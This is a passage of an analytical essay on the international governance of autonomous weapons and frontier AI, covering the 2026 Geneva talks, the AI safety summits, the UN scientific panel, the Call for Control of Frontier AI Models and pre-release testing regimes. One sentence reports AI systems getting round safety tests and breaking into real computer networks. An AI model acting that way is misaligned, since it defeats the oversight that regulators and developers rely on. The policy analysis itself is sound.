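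That month a General Assembly committee also voted on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* announced the result. Resolutions of this kind create no legal duty, and states can pass them by majority, so the vote measures endorsement, which is the kind of success that is easiest to achieve.

When the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, the convention had 128 parties, and any of them could block a decision. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. Being open to negotiating an instrument commits a government to much less than supporting one, so the number of firm supporters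 is probably smaller than 98. At least 65 of the states that voted for the resolution in October were not among the 98.

The most ambitious governments, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, wanted a binding protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), again citing the Guardian, reports that they wanted the parties to negotiate it within a year. A majority initially backed a deadline of 2028.

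The United States preferred voluntary norms and wanted to leave controls largely to individual states, in line with the existing laws of war. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that any talks must respect national defence interests. Israel also opposed a timetable. According to accounts of the final night, the objectors were Russia and the United States.

China's position is more ambiguous. Since 2018 it has sent signals that observers took as support for a ban on using these weapons, but not on developing or making them. In a 2022 working paper it proposed to prohibit only "unacceptable" systems, which it described by features such as being impossible to stop once launched. No sensible army would want a weapon it could not stop, so such a ban would barely restrict China. China can thus appear to favour regulation while keeping nearly all its options, much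 as states could sign the 1899 ban on gas shells because they did not expect to need them.

Løvold (2026) followed the drafting from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He favours a treaty and is scathing about the outcome, but his account is the most detailed. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of the main proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some wanted to "consider and formulate" rather than "negotiate", and others wanted an "instrument" rather than a "protocol", the convention's term for a binding addition.

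A compromise proposed on Friday afternoon called for a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what that meant. During the night supporters of a treaty gave way repeatedly. They accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would become a protocol, then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning they offered to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and delegates in the corridors said that its head of delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

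The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The parties will decide only afterwards whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and they will need consensus for that too.

The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward", while the campaign called it a watered-down mandate. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. The change from the 2023 mandate is real but small. The group must now produce an instrument rather than a set of elements for one, and it has a deadline. But the legal form is as open as before, and one government could still block the result.

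If the campaign's count is roughly right, about half of all UN members are at least willing to negotiate a binding rule. That is well past the one-third mark in Finnemore and Sikkink's model, yet no cascade has followed. Supporters of the theory can fairly answer that being willing to negotiate a rule is not the same as adopting it, and that a cascade also requires some critical states. Even so, a forecaster who relied on the number of friendly governments would have been too optimistic about this conference.

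The case is easier to explain by the venue, what states would have to give up, and the role of critical states. The governments that have autonomous weapons, or expect to have them soon, are the ones that would lose something, and the consensus rule gives each of them a veto. This also fits the view that power and interest decide which rules states accept.

Russia's resistance fits that view less well. A new protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could have avoided any legal obligation by letting the others negotiate and then declining to join. Instead it spent a night resisting the word "negotiate". A government that thought norms had no effect on outsiders would have little reason to do this. Russia behaved like a norm antipreneur that expects a rule to harm it even if it never signs, because allies, customers and neutral governments would start to judge its weapons by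 that rule. The record of one conference cannot rule out more mundane explanations, such as the missing instructions from Moscow or a general dislike of new arms control.

A ban has also become harder to achieve with time. In the early years, opponents said it was too soon to regulate weapons that did not exist. Since then, armies have begun using AI to help select targets, and governments now have programmes and suppliers to protect. A preventive ban was possible earlier, while diplomats in Geneva were still arguing over definitions.

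### Why campaigners have not left for a separate treaty

Landmine campaigners faced the same consensus rule in 1996, and Canada solved the problem by inviting willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. The campaign against autonomous weapons had begun publicly discussing such a move by 2019. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the convention.

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the existing talks for a separate process, which they argued would probably fail without a champion and a larger group of supporters. Only 30 parties then supported a ban. Most were from the Global South, and Austria was the only EU member among them. Norway and Canada, which had led earlier campaigns, were fairly quiet. Rosert and Sauer admitted that numbers had not been decisive for cluster munitions. Only 25 states had supported a declaration on those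 weapons when Norway invited governments to Oslo, and that process produced a treaty.

Most of the conditions that earlier research found missing have since appeared. Ireland and Brazil lead the effort, France and Germany have supported negotiations, and the coalition includes both Western states and the Global South. Lack of support therefore no longer explains why the talks in Geneva have not produced a treaty.

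Part of the answer is that many supporters want a treaty in this forum. Brazil's statement for 42 countries spoke of negotiations "within the CCW" (the convention), and the Irish proposal asked for a protocol to it. A government can support both without intending to sign a treaty that Russia and the United States have rejected. France and Germany might well hesitate to sign one, since they are strengthening their armies in response to Russia.

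States also have military reasons to reject a ban. Unlike a country that clears its minefields, one that gives up autonomous weapons is no safer if its enemies keep them, and its own forces may be slower or easier to jam. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty for a similar reason, though landmines are a much older and simpler weapon. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably attract few of the states that border Russia, and any that joined might later leave.

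The new mandate also makes it harder for governments to leave the talks and negotiate a treaty elsewhere. In 1996 the parties to the convention had finished revising their rules on mines, so governments that wanted stricter rules had nothing left to wait for in Geneva. This time an expert group will be working until the end of 2028. Hesitant governments can say it deserves a chance, and a country that organized a rival conference would have to explain why it was undermining talks it had just voted to extend.

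A separate treaty would still have advantages. Drafters could include prohibitions, and if the text were adopted by a two-thirds vote, one delegation could not remove them. Members would have to apply the rules to their own forces and arms manufacturers, some of which are large exporters. If Bower is right about landmines, the treaty would also put pressure on countries outside it, because their allies would ask how a weapon works before joining an operation that uses it. That pressure might be weaker than it was for landmines, because the United States valued mines much less than it now values autonomy.

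By leaving the Geneva talks, supporters would lose the chance to bind the countries whose conduct matters most, because several of the states likely to use autonomous weapons on a large scale would not join a treaty negotiated elsewhere. The treaty on the prohibition of nuclear weapons, which most UN members negotiated in 2017 after a vote in the General Assembly, created a binding ban, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. The loss is smaller if Russia and the United States would also block a binding protocol in Geneva in 2028, because staying would then only delay a treaty by two years.

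Rosert and Sauer's third recommendation falls between these options. They argue that the convention does not strictly require consensus, so its parties could start deciding by majority. Supporters would keep the forum and its membership and lose only the veto. The parties had a clear majority in November 2026 and did not use it. A chair who called a vote would break with decades of practice, and Russia and the United States might then leave. That would turn the convention into the separate treaty its supporters had hoped to avoid. Governments may also want to keep their own veto on other weapons.

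The remaining alternative is the General Assembly, which could open negotiations by majority vote and let every UN member attend, including the objectors. The 163 votes in October suggest that a majority exists, though support would be smaller for a binding treaty than for a resolution. Any of these routes would need a few governments willing to antagonize both Washington and Moscow. Austria, Ireland and the other members of the seven-state bloc are the obvious candidates, and they have until 2028 to judge whether France and Germany would join them.

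## How AI safety reached governments' agendas, from Bletchley to Bridgetown

The Geneva talks cover only weapons. Governments took up the dangers of general-purpose AI, which can write, program and plan, much faster and in other meetings. A year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, ministers from the United States and China attended the same summit at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that AI might cause catastrophic harm. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

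That is about 70 per cent of the UN's members, so AI is clearly on the agenda. The count is much weaker evidence of agreement, because it includes both leaders who fear losing control of the technology and leaders who fear that their countries will never get it. Starting the count in 2017 also makes the trend look stronger, since few leaders had much reason to mention AI then. By November 2026 only 32 states had signed the main declaration on controlling the most advanced models.

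### The policy window of 2023

In 2023 nobody could point to victims of an AI system that had escaped control, but ChatGPT had made the problem visible by letting millions of people see for themselves what AI could do. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, that March. Scientists then explained why such systems might be dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May to speak freely about the risks. That month the Center for AI Safety, a small American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

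The sentence is an example of grafting, because it linked AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already accepted as their responsibility. The signatures of company leaders were more unusual. Manufacturers seldom warn that their own product might cause human extinction, so the warning was hard to dismiss as technophobia. But some critics suspected that the companies wanted rules that would burden smaller rivals, and others thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already doing. DuPont's history suggests that the first suspicion can be correct and the danger still be real, since the company expected to profit from limits on CFCs, which did destroy ozone.

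Kingdon's other two streams were also ready. Companies and a few non-profits had begun testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, so officials had a remedy available that did not require a ban. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted a leading role for his country outside the European Union. He met the heads of the main AI companies in May and announced in June that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

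Sunak did roughly what Canada had done for landmines, but invited a very different group of countries. Canada invited governments that wanted a ban and gave them a date for signing it, whereas Sunak invited the countries that were building the technology, including China, over objections from members of his own party. The critical states therefore took part from the start, but he could ask them to agree only to things that none of them opposed.

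### Four summits and a changing subject

The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was the first of four, and each host gave the series a different emphasis.

| Summit | Emphasis | Countries that endorsed the main statement | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Catastrophic risk from the most advanced models | 28 and the EU, including the United States and China | None of those attending |
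| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion together | 27 and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, access and sustainability | About 60, including China and India | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Benefits for poorer countries | More than 80, including the United States, China and Britain | None of the leading AI powers |

At Bletchley, governments agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also commissioned an international review of the science, which Bengio later led. In Seoul they kept the risk language but put "safe, innovative and inclusive" in the title of the leaders' declaration. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement.

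The Paris summit broke with the earlier ones. France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and used it partly to attract investment. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The United States then declined to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain also declined, but for roughly opposite reasons. Its government complained that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

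A year later India hosted the first summit in the series held in a developing country, which emphasized spreading the benefits of AI. More than eighty countries, including the United States, endorsed a voluntary declaration. At the same meeting, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could take both positions because the declaration required nothing from it.

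The number of endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the statements contained less about catastrophic risk. Britain invited only a small group, which explains some of the growth. But the pattern is also what one would expect if governments sign most readily when signing requires the least of them.

The subject changed partly because Sunak lost office in July 2024 and Donald Trump returned to the White House the following January. The catastrophes that scientists had warned about in 2023 had also not happened, and their warnings lost force as time passed. The hosts had their own interests too. France had an AI industry to promote, and India could speak for countries that had no advanced models and wanted access to them.

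Inclusion was already on the agenda at Bletchley, where the declaration mentioned helping developing countries build their own capacity. In his speech there, UN secretary-general António Guterres argued for the UN as the venue for AI governance, presenting it as the "inclusive, equitable and universal platform" (UN News, *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight*, 2023). A forum of 28 invited countries could move quickly, but the other 165 UN members had no say in it.

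### The UN's panel and dialogue

Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in 2023. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, with helping to produce two permanent institutions, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues have some stake in this account because they work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had proposed a panel like one of these institutions to the advisory body.

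The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. They assess existing research on the opportunities and risks of AI and report once a year. Their work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and military uses are outside their mandate. The panel is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. When the UN General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states were in favour and only the United States and Paraguay were against. The United States could have blocked the panel in a forum that works by consensus, but not in the Assembly.

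The other institution, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting open to every UN member. Governments first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again next May. GDN Online reported that the organisers did not intend the first meeting to produce a treaty, and it ended with a summary by its two chairs.

The Dialogue's main achievement so far is attendance. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay 2026), co-written by Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, reports that 170 countries attended. Guterres has said that 111 of the participants had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, because UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but it is probably fair if applied only to the summits.

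Finlay and Bogantes Zamora chaired the safety discussions in Geneva and support the process, which gives their criticisms some weight. The scientists on the panel work separately from the diplomats and have no formal channel into their discussions. Unlike the climate panel, the AI panel also has no trust fund to pay for delegates from poorer countries. The ozone treaty shows what might be lost without a formal channel. Its expert panels mattered because members had already agreed to adjust their limits in light of the experts' findings, whereas the governments that receive the AI panel's reports have no limits to adjust.

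The panel's findings can also be framed in more than one way. In June 2026 its members warned that AI could do catastrophic damage by itself or in the hands of people who misuse it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Hickok and colleagues, describing the preliminary report that the panel presented in July, highlight human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. Readers of either summary could conclude that the scientists had endorsed the readers' own priorities.

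### The coalition of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the discussion returned to safety. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX publicly called for slower development. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had just told G20 finance ministers that a weakness in one widely used model could spread quickly through the world's banks. The danger was also no longer only a forecast, because governments had seen AI systems get round safety tests and break into real computer networks.

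The new coalition began among heads of government. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, describe how Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, and had a reply within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Carney was discussing regulation with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, at around the same time. On 21 September Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published the result, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full. "Frontier" here means the most capable models of the day. The signatories made three requests:

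- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

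The Call's wording is firmer on testing, which is to be "mandatory", than on the proposed institution, which is something to "explore". However, the signatories address the testing request to companies, which cannot oblige one another to test, rather than to legislatures, which could oblige them all. The Call has no legal force, so signing it counts as endorsement in the sense used for the other cases.

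Twenty-two people signed at launch, representing twenty countries and the European Commission. Most were European, including the leaders of Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Ireland, but the list also included Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted the next day that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. France was on the list two days later, and by 20 November the list had grown to 32 states and the Commission. The United States and China, which make nearly all the models in question, have stayed out. Britain is an odd case because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI when Britain takes over the G20.

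Thirty-two states are about a sixth of the UN's members, half of the one-third that Finnemore and Sikkink treat as the usual minimum for a tipping point. The number may grow, since the Call is only weeks old, but eleven or twelve additions in two months, after the first week's publicity, do not look like a cascade.

### What Bridgetown produced

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The United States sent a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. The agenda excluded military uses, and nobody planned to negotiate a text.

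Two easily confused requests came out of the summit. The *Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity* urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' ability to use and test AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants proposed regional pools of specialised AI chips, so that every country would have a basic supply of computing power. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The emphasis on capacity, however, is closer to New Delhi's priorities than to Helsinki's.

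The other request came from Guterres, who asked member states to develop, "within the next year", a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent and credible oversight. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage these things alone. But in the version the summit issued, quoted in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the request is only that states "begin discussions" on the framework. Gill had already told reporters that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own national systems.

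Lloyd Axworthy's deadline for a landmine treaty worked, but he was going to host the signing himself and had Austria's draft to work from. Nobody has published a draft of the framework, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. When he spoke, governments had not yet chosen his successor, whom he can only advise. If the new secretary-general has other priorities, little will probably happen that year.

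### How the coalition compares with the landmine core group

Canada, Norway and South Africa, which were prominent in the landmine campaign, signed the Call on its first day. Støre and Carney can lead on AI because Washington refuses to, which fits Petrova's argument about middle powers well. Støre more or less said so when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that some leaders "step forward" to take responsibility, and contrasted them with an American president who cared only about beating China.

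Finland, Estonia and Latvia also signed at launch, and all three had left the landmine treaty in the previous ten months. The two decisions are consistent, because these countries fear a neighbour that uses mines and have no frontier models to give up. This suggests that a government's general enthusiasm for norms does not predict whether it will support a particular one. The sacrifice the rule would require of that government is a better predictor.

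The landmine group also had a popular base that the new coalition lacks. Aid and human rights organisations were pressing one simple demand before any state took it up, whereas the Call started with heads of government and campaign groups have mostly reacted to it. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' words on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and asked for practical solutions. A coalition that starts with leaders can act quickly, but it can also dissolve when they lose an election, with no large movement to embarrass their successors.

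The larger difference is how much each member can achieve alone. Mozambique made its farmers safer by clearing its own mines. If Norway required every model built there to pass independent tests, the rule would have almost no effect, because the relevant models come from California and a few Chinese cities. The signatories are asking for a rule that would burden almost only non-signatories, which is why signing was easy and achieves so little.

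They have some leverage. The EU is a market that American companies would not want to lose, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only firm that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of his own Paris Call, a separate statement signed by 18 leaders and 11 AI company heads. That resembles the trade restrictions of the Montreal Protocol and carries the same risk that outsiders retaliate. A coalition of 32 states that includes most of the EU might be large enough to try this, but the Call itself contains no such condition.

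### The opponents and their arguments

The leading norm antipreneur is the American government. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that in his speech there on 22 September, Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and said that the United States would encourage the technology rather than rein it in. A week later he hosted American technology executives who signed a voluntary safety accord.

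His administration makes three independent arguments. The first is that Americans, not an international body, should decide how to govern American companies. The second is that China would gain if the United States slowed down and China did not. The third is that AI brings growth, and that companies can police themselves at less cost than regulators would impose. In the industry, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta take the same side and want to press ahead at full speed, according to the Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026).

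The argument about competition is the most serious. It describes a real free-rider problem, much like the one countries faced when deciding alone whether to give up CFCs. But it applies only to acting alone, and a verified agreement that bound China would answer it. Supporters of the Call could say that Trump's objection to unilateral restraint is the best reason for the institution he rejects. A government that firmly holds the sovereignty argument, however, would refuse even a perfect treaty.

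China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes. Guterres opened its World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July by saying that governing AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies. That message suits Beijing, which can present itself as the friend of countries that the Americans ignore. But China has not signed the Call. In Bloomfield's terms it looks like a competitor entrepreneur, which promotes its own version of a norm instead of arguing against having one. Its record on autonomous weapons, where it backed a ban on systems that no army would want, is a reason to wait for details before counting it as a supporter.

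Even the coalition has mixed motives. Macron told the General Assembly that a global race to build frontier models was under way and that France meant to take part. He wants France to be able to audit others' models and also to build its own. If French companies catch up, the norm will burden France more, and France may become less keen on it.

Opponents have less need to win arguments here than they had in Geneva. No delegation can veto a declaration it has not signed, so the United States has done nothing to stop the Call, the panel or the Bridgetown summit. But an American refusal works as well as a veto as long as supporters need American companies to change their behaviour.

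### Does the framing matter?

Leaders at the General Assembly described at least four problems. Guterres spoke of technology without accountability. The Brazilian president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attacked a few large companies for running "a race with no ethical boundaries", and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, worried that the benefits would be spread unevenly. Trump saw regulators as the only problem. The Elders, a group of former statesmen and women that Nelson Mandela founded, want the term "AI safety" broadened to cover social, political and economic harm.

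Advocates disagree about whether these frames help or hurt one another. A common worry is that talk of catastrophe crowds out concern about discrimination, surveillance or lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, a cause of harm today, or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. Participants were more worried about present harms than distant ones to begin with.

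This is good evidence against the crowding-out concern, at least for the public and over a short period. It is weaker evidence about which frame would win support for an international rule. Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, and someone can be very worried about AI and still not want the UN to supervise it. Foreign ministers also have to consider their country's industry, budget and alliances, which people reading a headline in a survey do not.

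The only evidence about governments is which texts they sign, and the texts differ in many other ways that could explain the signatures. More than eighty countries signed the New Delhi declaration, which is broad and undemanding, while 32 have signed the Call, which makes firmer requests. Støre and Stubb seem to have learned from both. They wrote about loss of control but also promised not to widen the gap in access to the benefits of AI, which may be why Kenya and South Africa signed alongside Germany and Canada. Blondeel and colleagues found a similar coalition in the campaign against fuel subsidies, whose supporters wanted the same measure for different reasons.

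Guterres has also tried to graft AI safety onto the norms that govern aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. He told the Security Council on 24 November that these technologies earned public trust because governments held their makers to account, and that the same standard should apply to AI, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. This frame has an advantage over extinction risk because governments already license medicines and aircraft, and few people see that licensing as a globalist scheme. It also points to a specific remedy, testing before release.

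Acting on the inclusion frame will take money. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity, and Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want funding to help poorer countries take part, but neither the Call nor the Bridgetown document commits anyone to a sum. India and China joined the ozone treaty only after rich countries had agreed to pay for compliance. If the new coalition wants most of the 111 newcomers to do more than attend, it will probably have to pay for their compliance too.

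## Evaluations: testing models before and after release

Testing is the AI safety measure with the widest support, and regulators license aircraft and medicines based on tests. Most governments and companies that have signed a statement on AI safety since 2023 have endorsed some form of testing. But the forms are quite different, and the differences can determine whether a developer may release a dangerous model.

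### What a testing rule has to settle

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and officials worry that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Someone has to add that danger to the list of risks to test for and write a test for it. Testers can ask the model questions that only an expert could answer. They can also give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how well each group does.

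The finished product has safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. To learn what a skilled user could extract by defeating them, outside testers also need a version without safeguards and enough time to work with it. Someone then compares the results with a threshold, preferably one set beforehand so that the company cannot change it to suit a launch date. A bad result needs a consequence, such as stronger safeguards, a delay or no release. Testing has to continue after release because users connect models to new tools and find abilities that testers missed.

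Four texts show how much the answers vary. The first is a set of promises companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The second is a code of practice the European Union published in 2025 to help companies comply with its AI Act. The other two, the White House Accord and the Paris Call, date from autumn 2026.

| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
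| Who tests | The company, with outsiders where appropriate | The company and usually independent outsiders | The company, and an auditor it hires checks its controls | The company, with independent outsiders where appropriate |
| Stage | Before release and afterwards | Before release and afterwards | Training and deployment | The model's whole life |
| Outsiders' access | Unspecified | Enough to do the test properly | Unspecified | Unspecified |
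| Dangers | Severe risks, which each company identifies | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, models that break into other systems | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Threshold | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own and justifies it to regulators | None | None |
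| After a bad result | No release if the company cannot reduce the risk enough | No release if the company cannot reduce the risk enough | The company fixes the problem | No fixed consequence |

The two texts of 2026 give outsiders a more prominent role than the Seoul commitments did, but neither ties test results to release decisions. An auditor under the Accord could find that a company's controls work as designed, but the model could still be dangerous.

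### From Seoul to Brussels

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, partly through independent experts. Sixteen companies went further at Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Samsung, the French firm Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so.

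About a dozen of the twenty companies had published a framework by early 2025, and nobody had the power to punish the rest. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments, because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that spring without publishing full details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring them. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the exchange is evidence that a norm exists, since a company that felt no obligation would probably not have answered, but it is not evidence that the norm changed the release date.

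Governments meanwhile built their own capacity to test. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body that evaluates models, in the week of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Commission launched a network of such institutes. Its members ran a trial joint test on a Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results, which complicates efforts to have one country rely on another's tests.

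The British and American institutes and the international network then dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias. That June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary presented the change as a break with regulation. The network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names may have been a retreat, or a concession to keep the Trump administration involved. Testing models for cyberattack and biological weapons risks continued, so at least this narrower work survived a change of government that ended much else.

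The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead obliges developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Regulators identify these models mainly by the computation used to train them. A code of practice fills in the details. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, found promising advances in early drafts of the code, even though political momentum had faded at the Paris summit.

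Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that refuse must satisfy the Act in some other way. The Act provides for fines from August 2026. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

### Two pacts in six weeks

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six American companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX), signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company monitors its models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board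 receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The arrangement resembles American company accounting after the energy firm Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large fees for advising the company. Congress responded by making independent board committees responsible for hiring auditors and creating a regulator to inspect the auditors. The Accord has a similar committee but no such regulator. No public body licenses AI auditors or defines what they must look for, and each company will choose and pay its own.

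The Accord creates no legal duty, though its text allows for later laws. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

Dates came later, from a White House task force that had formally adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines for what *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as four central goals. Each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), from the Chinese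 financial site CFi.CN, adds a roadmap for cybersecurity and biosecurity controls, also due by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are to follow by the end of January, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports a January date for board reviews too. The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the minimum standards those auditors might apply are due. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company that misses a date faces no penalty.

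The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting, and about fifty people took part, many by video. Six countries signed that day: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone had signed by the next day, and more leaders signed later. The first companies to sign included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models.

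The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. They also promised to share information about serious incidents, and the governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The repository may be the most useful of these commitments for a norm on testing, because outsiders could use it to compare companies' results.

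The developers' own promises are more guarded. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), they promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test a model before release could sign this without changing its practice. The developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down models they control, even during training and internal use, which goes beyond anything in the Accord, but they did not say when they would use those mechanisms.

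The word "verification" appears among the points of consensus in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) but not in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). No commitment in either version specifies who would verify what.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, rightly complained that the Paris Call is too weak. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it contains no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, though the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The Call's defenders could answer that a framework has to exist before anyone can write limits into it, as supporters of the 1985 ozone convention might also have argued.

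### Why testing is easy to adopt

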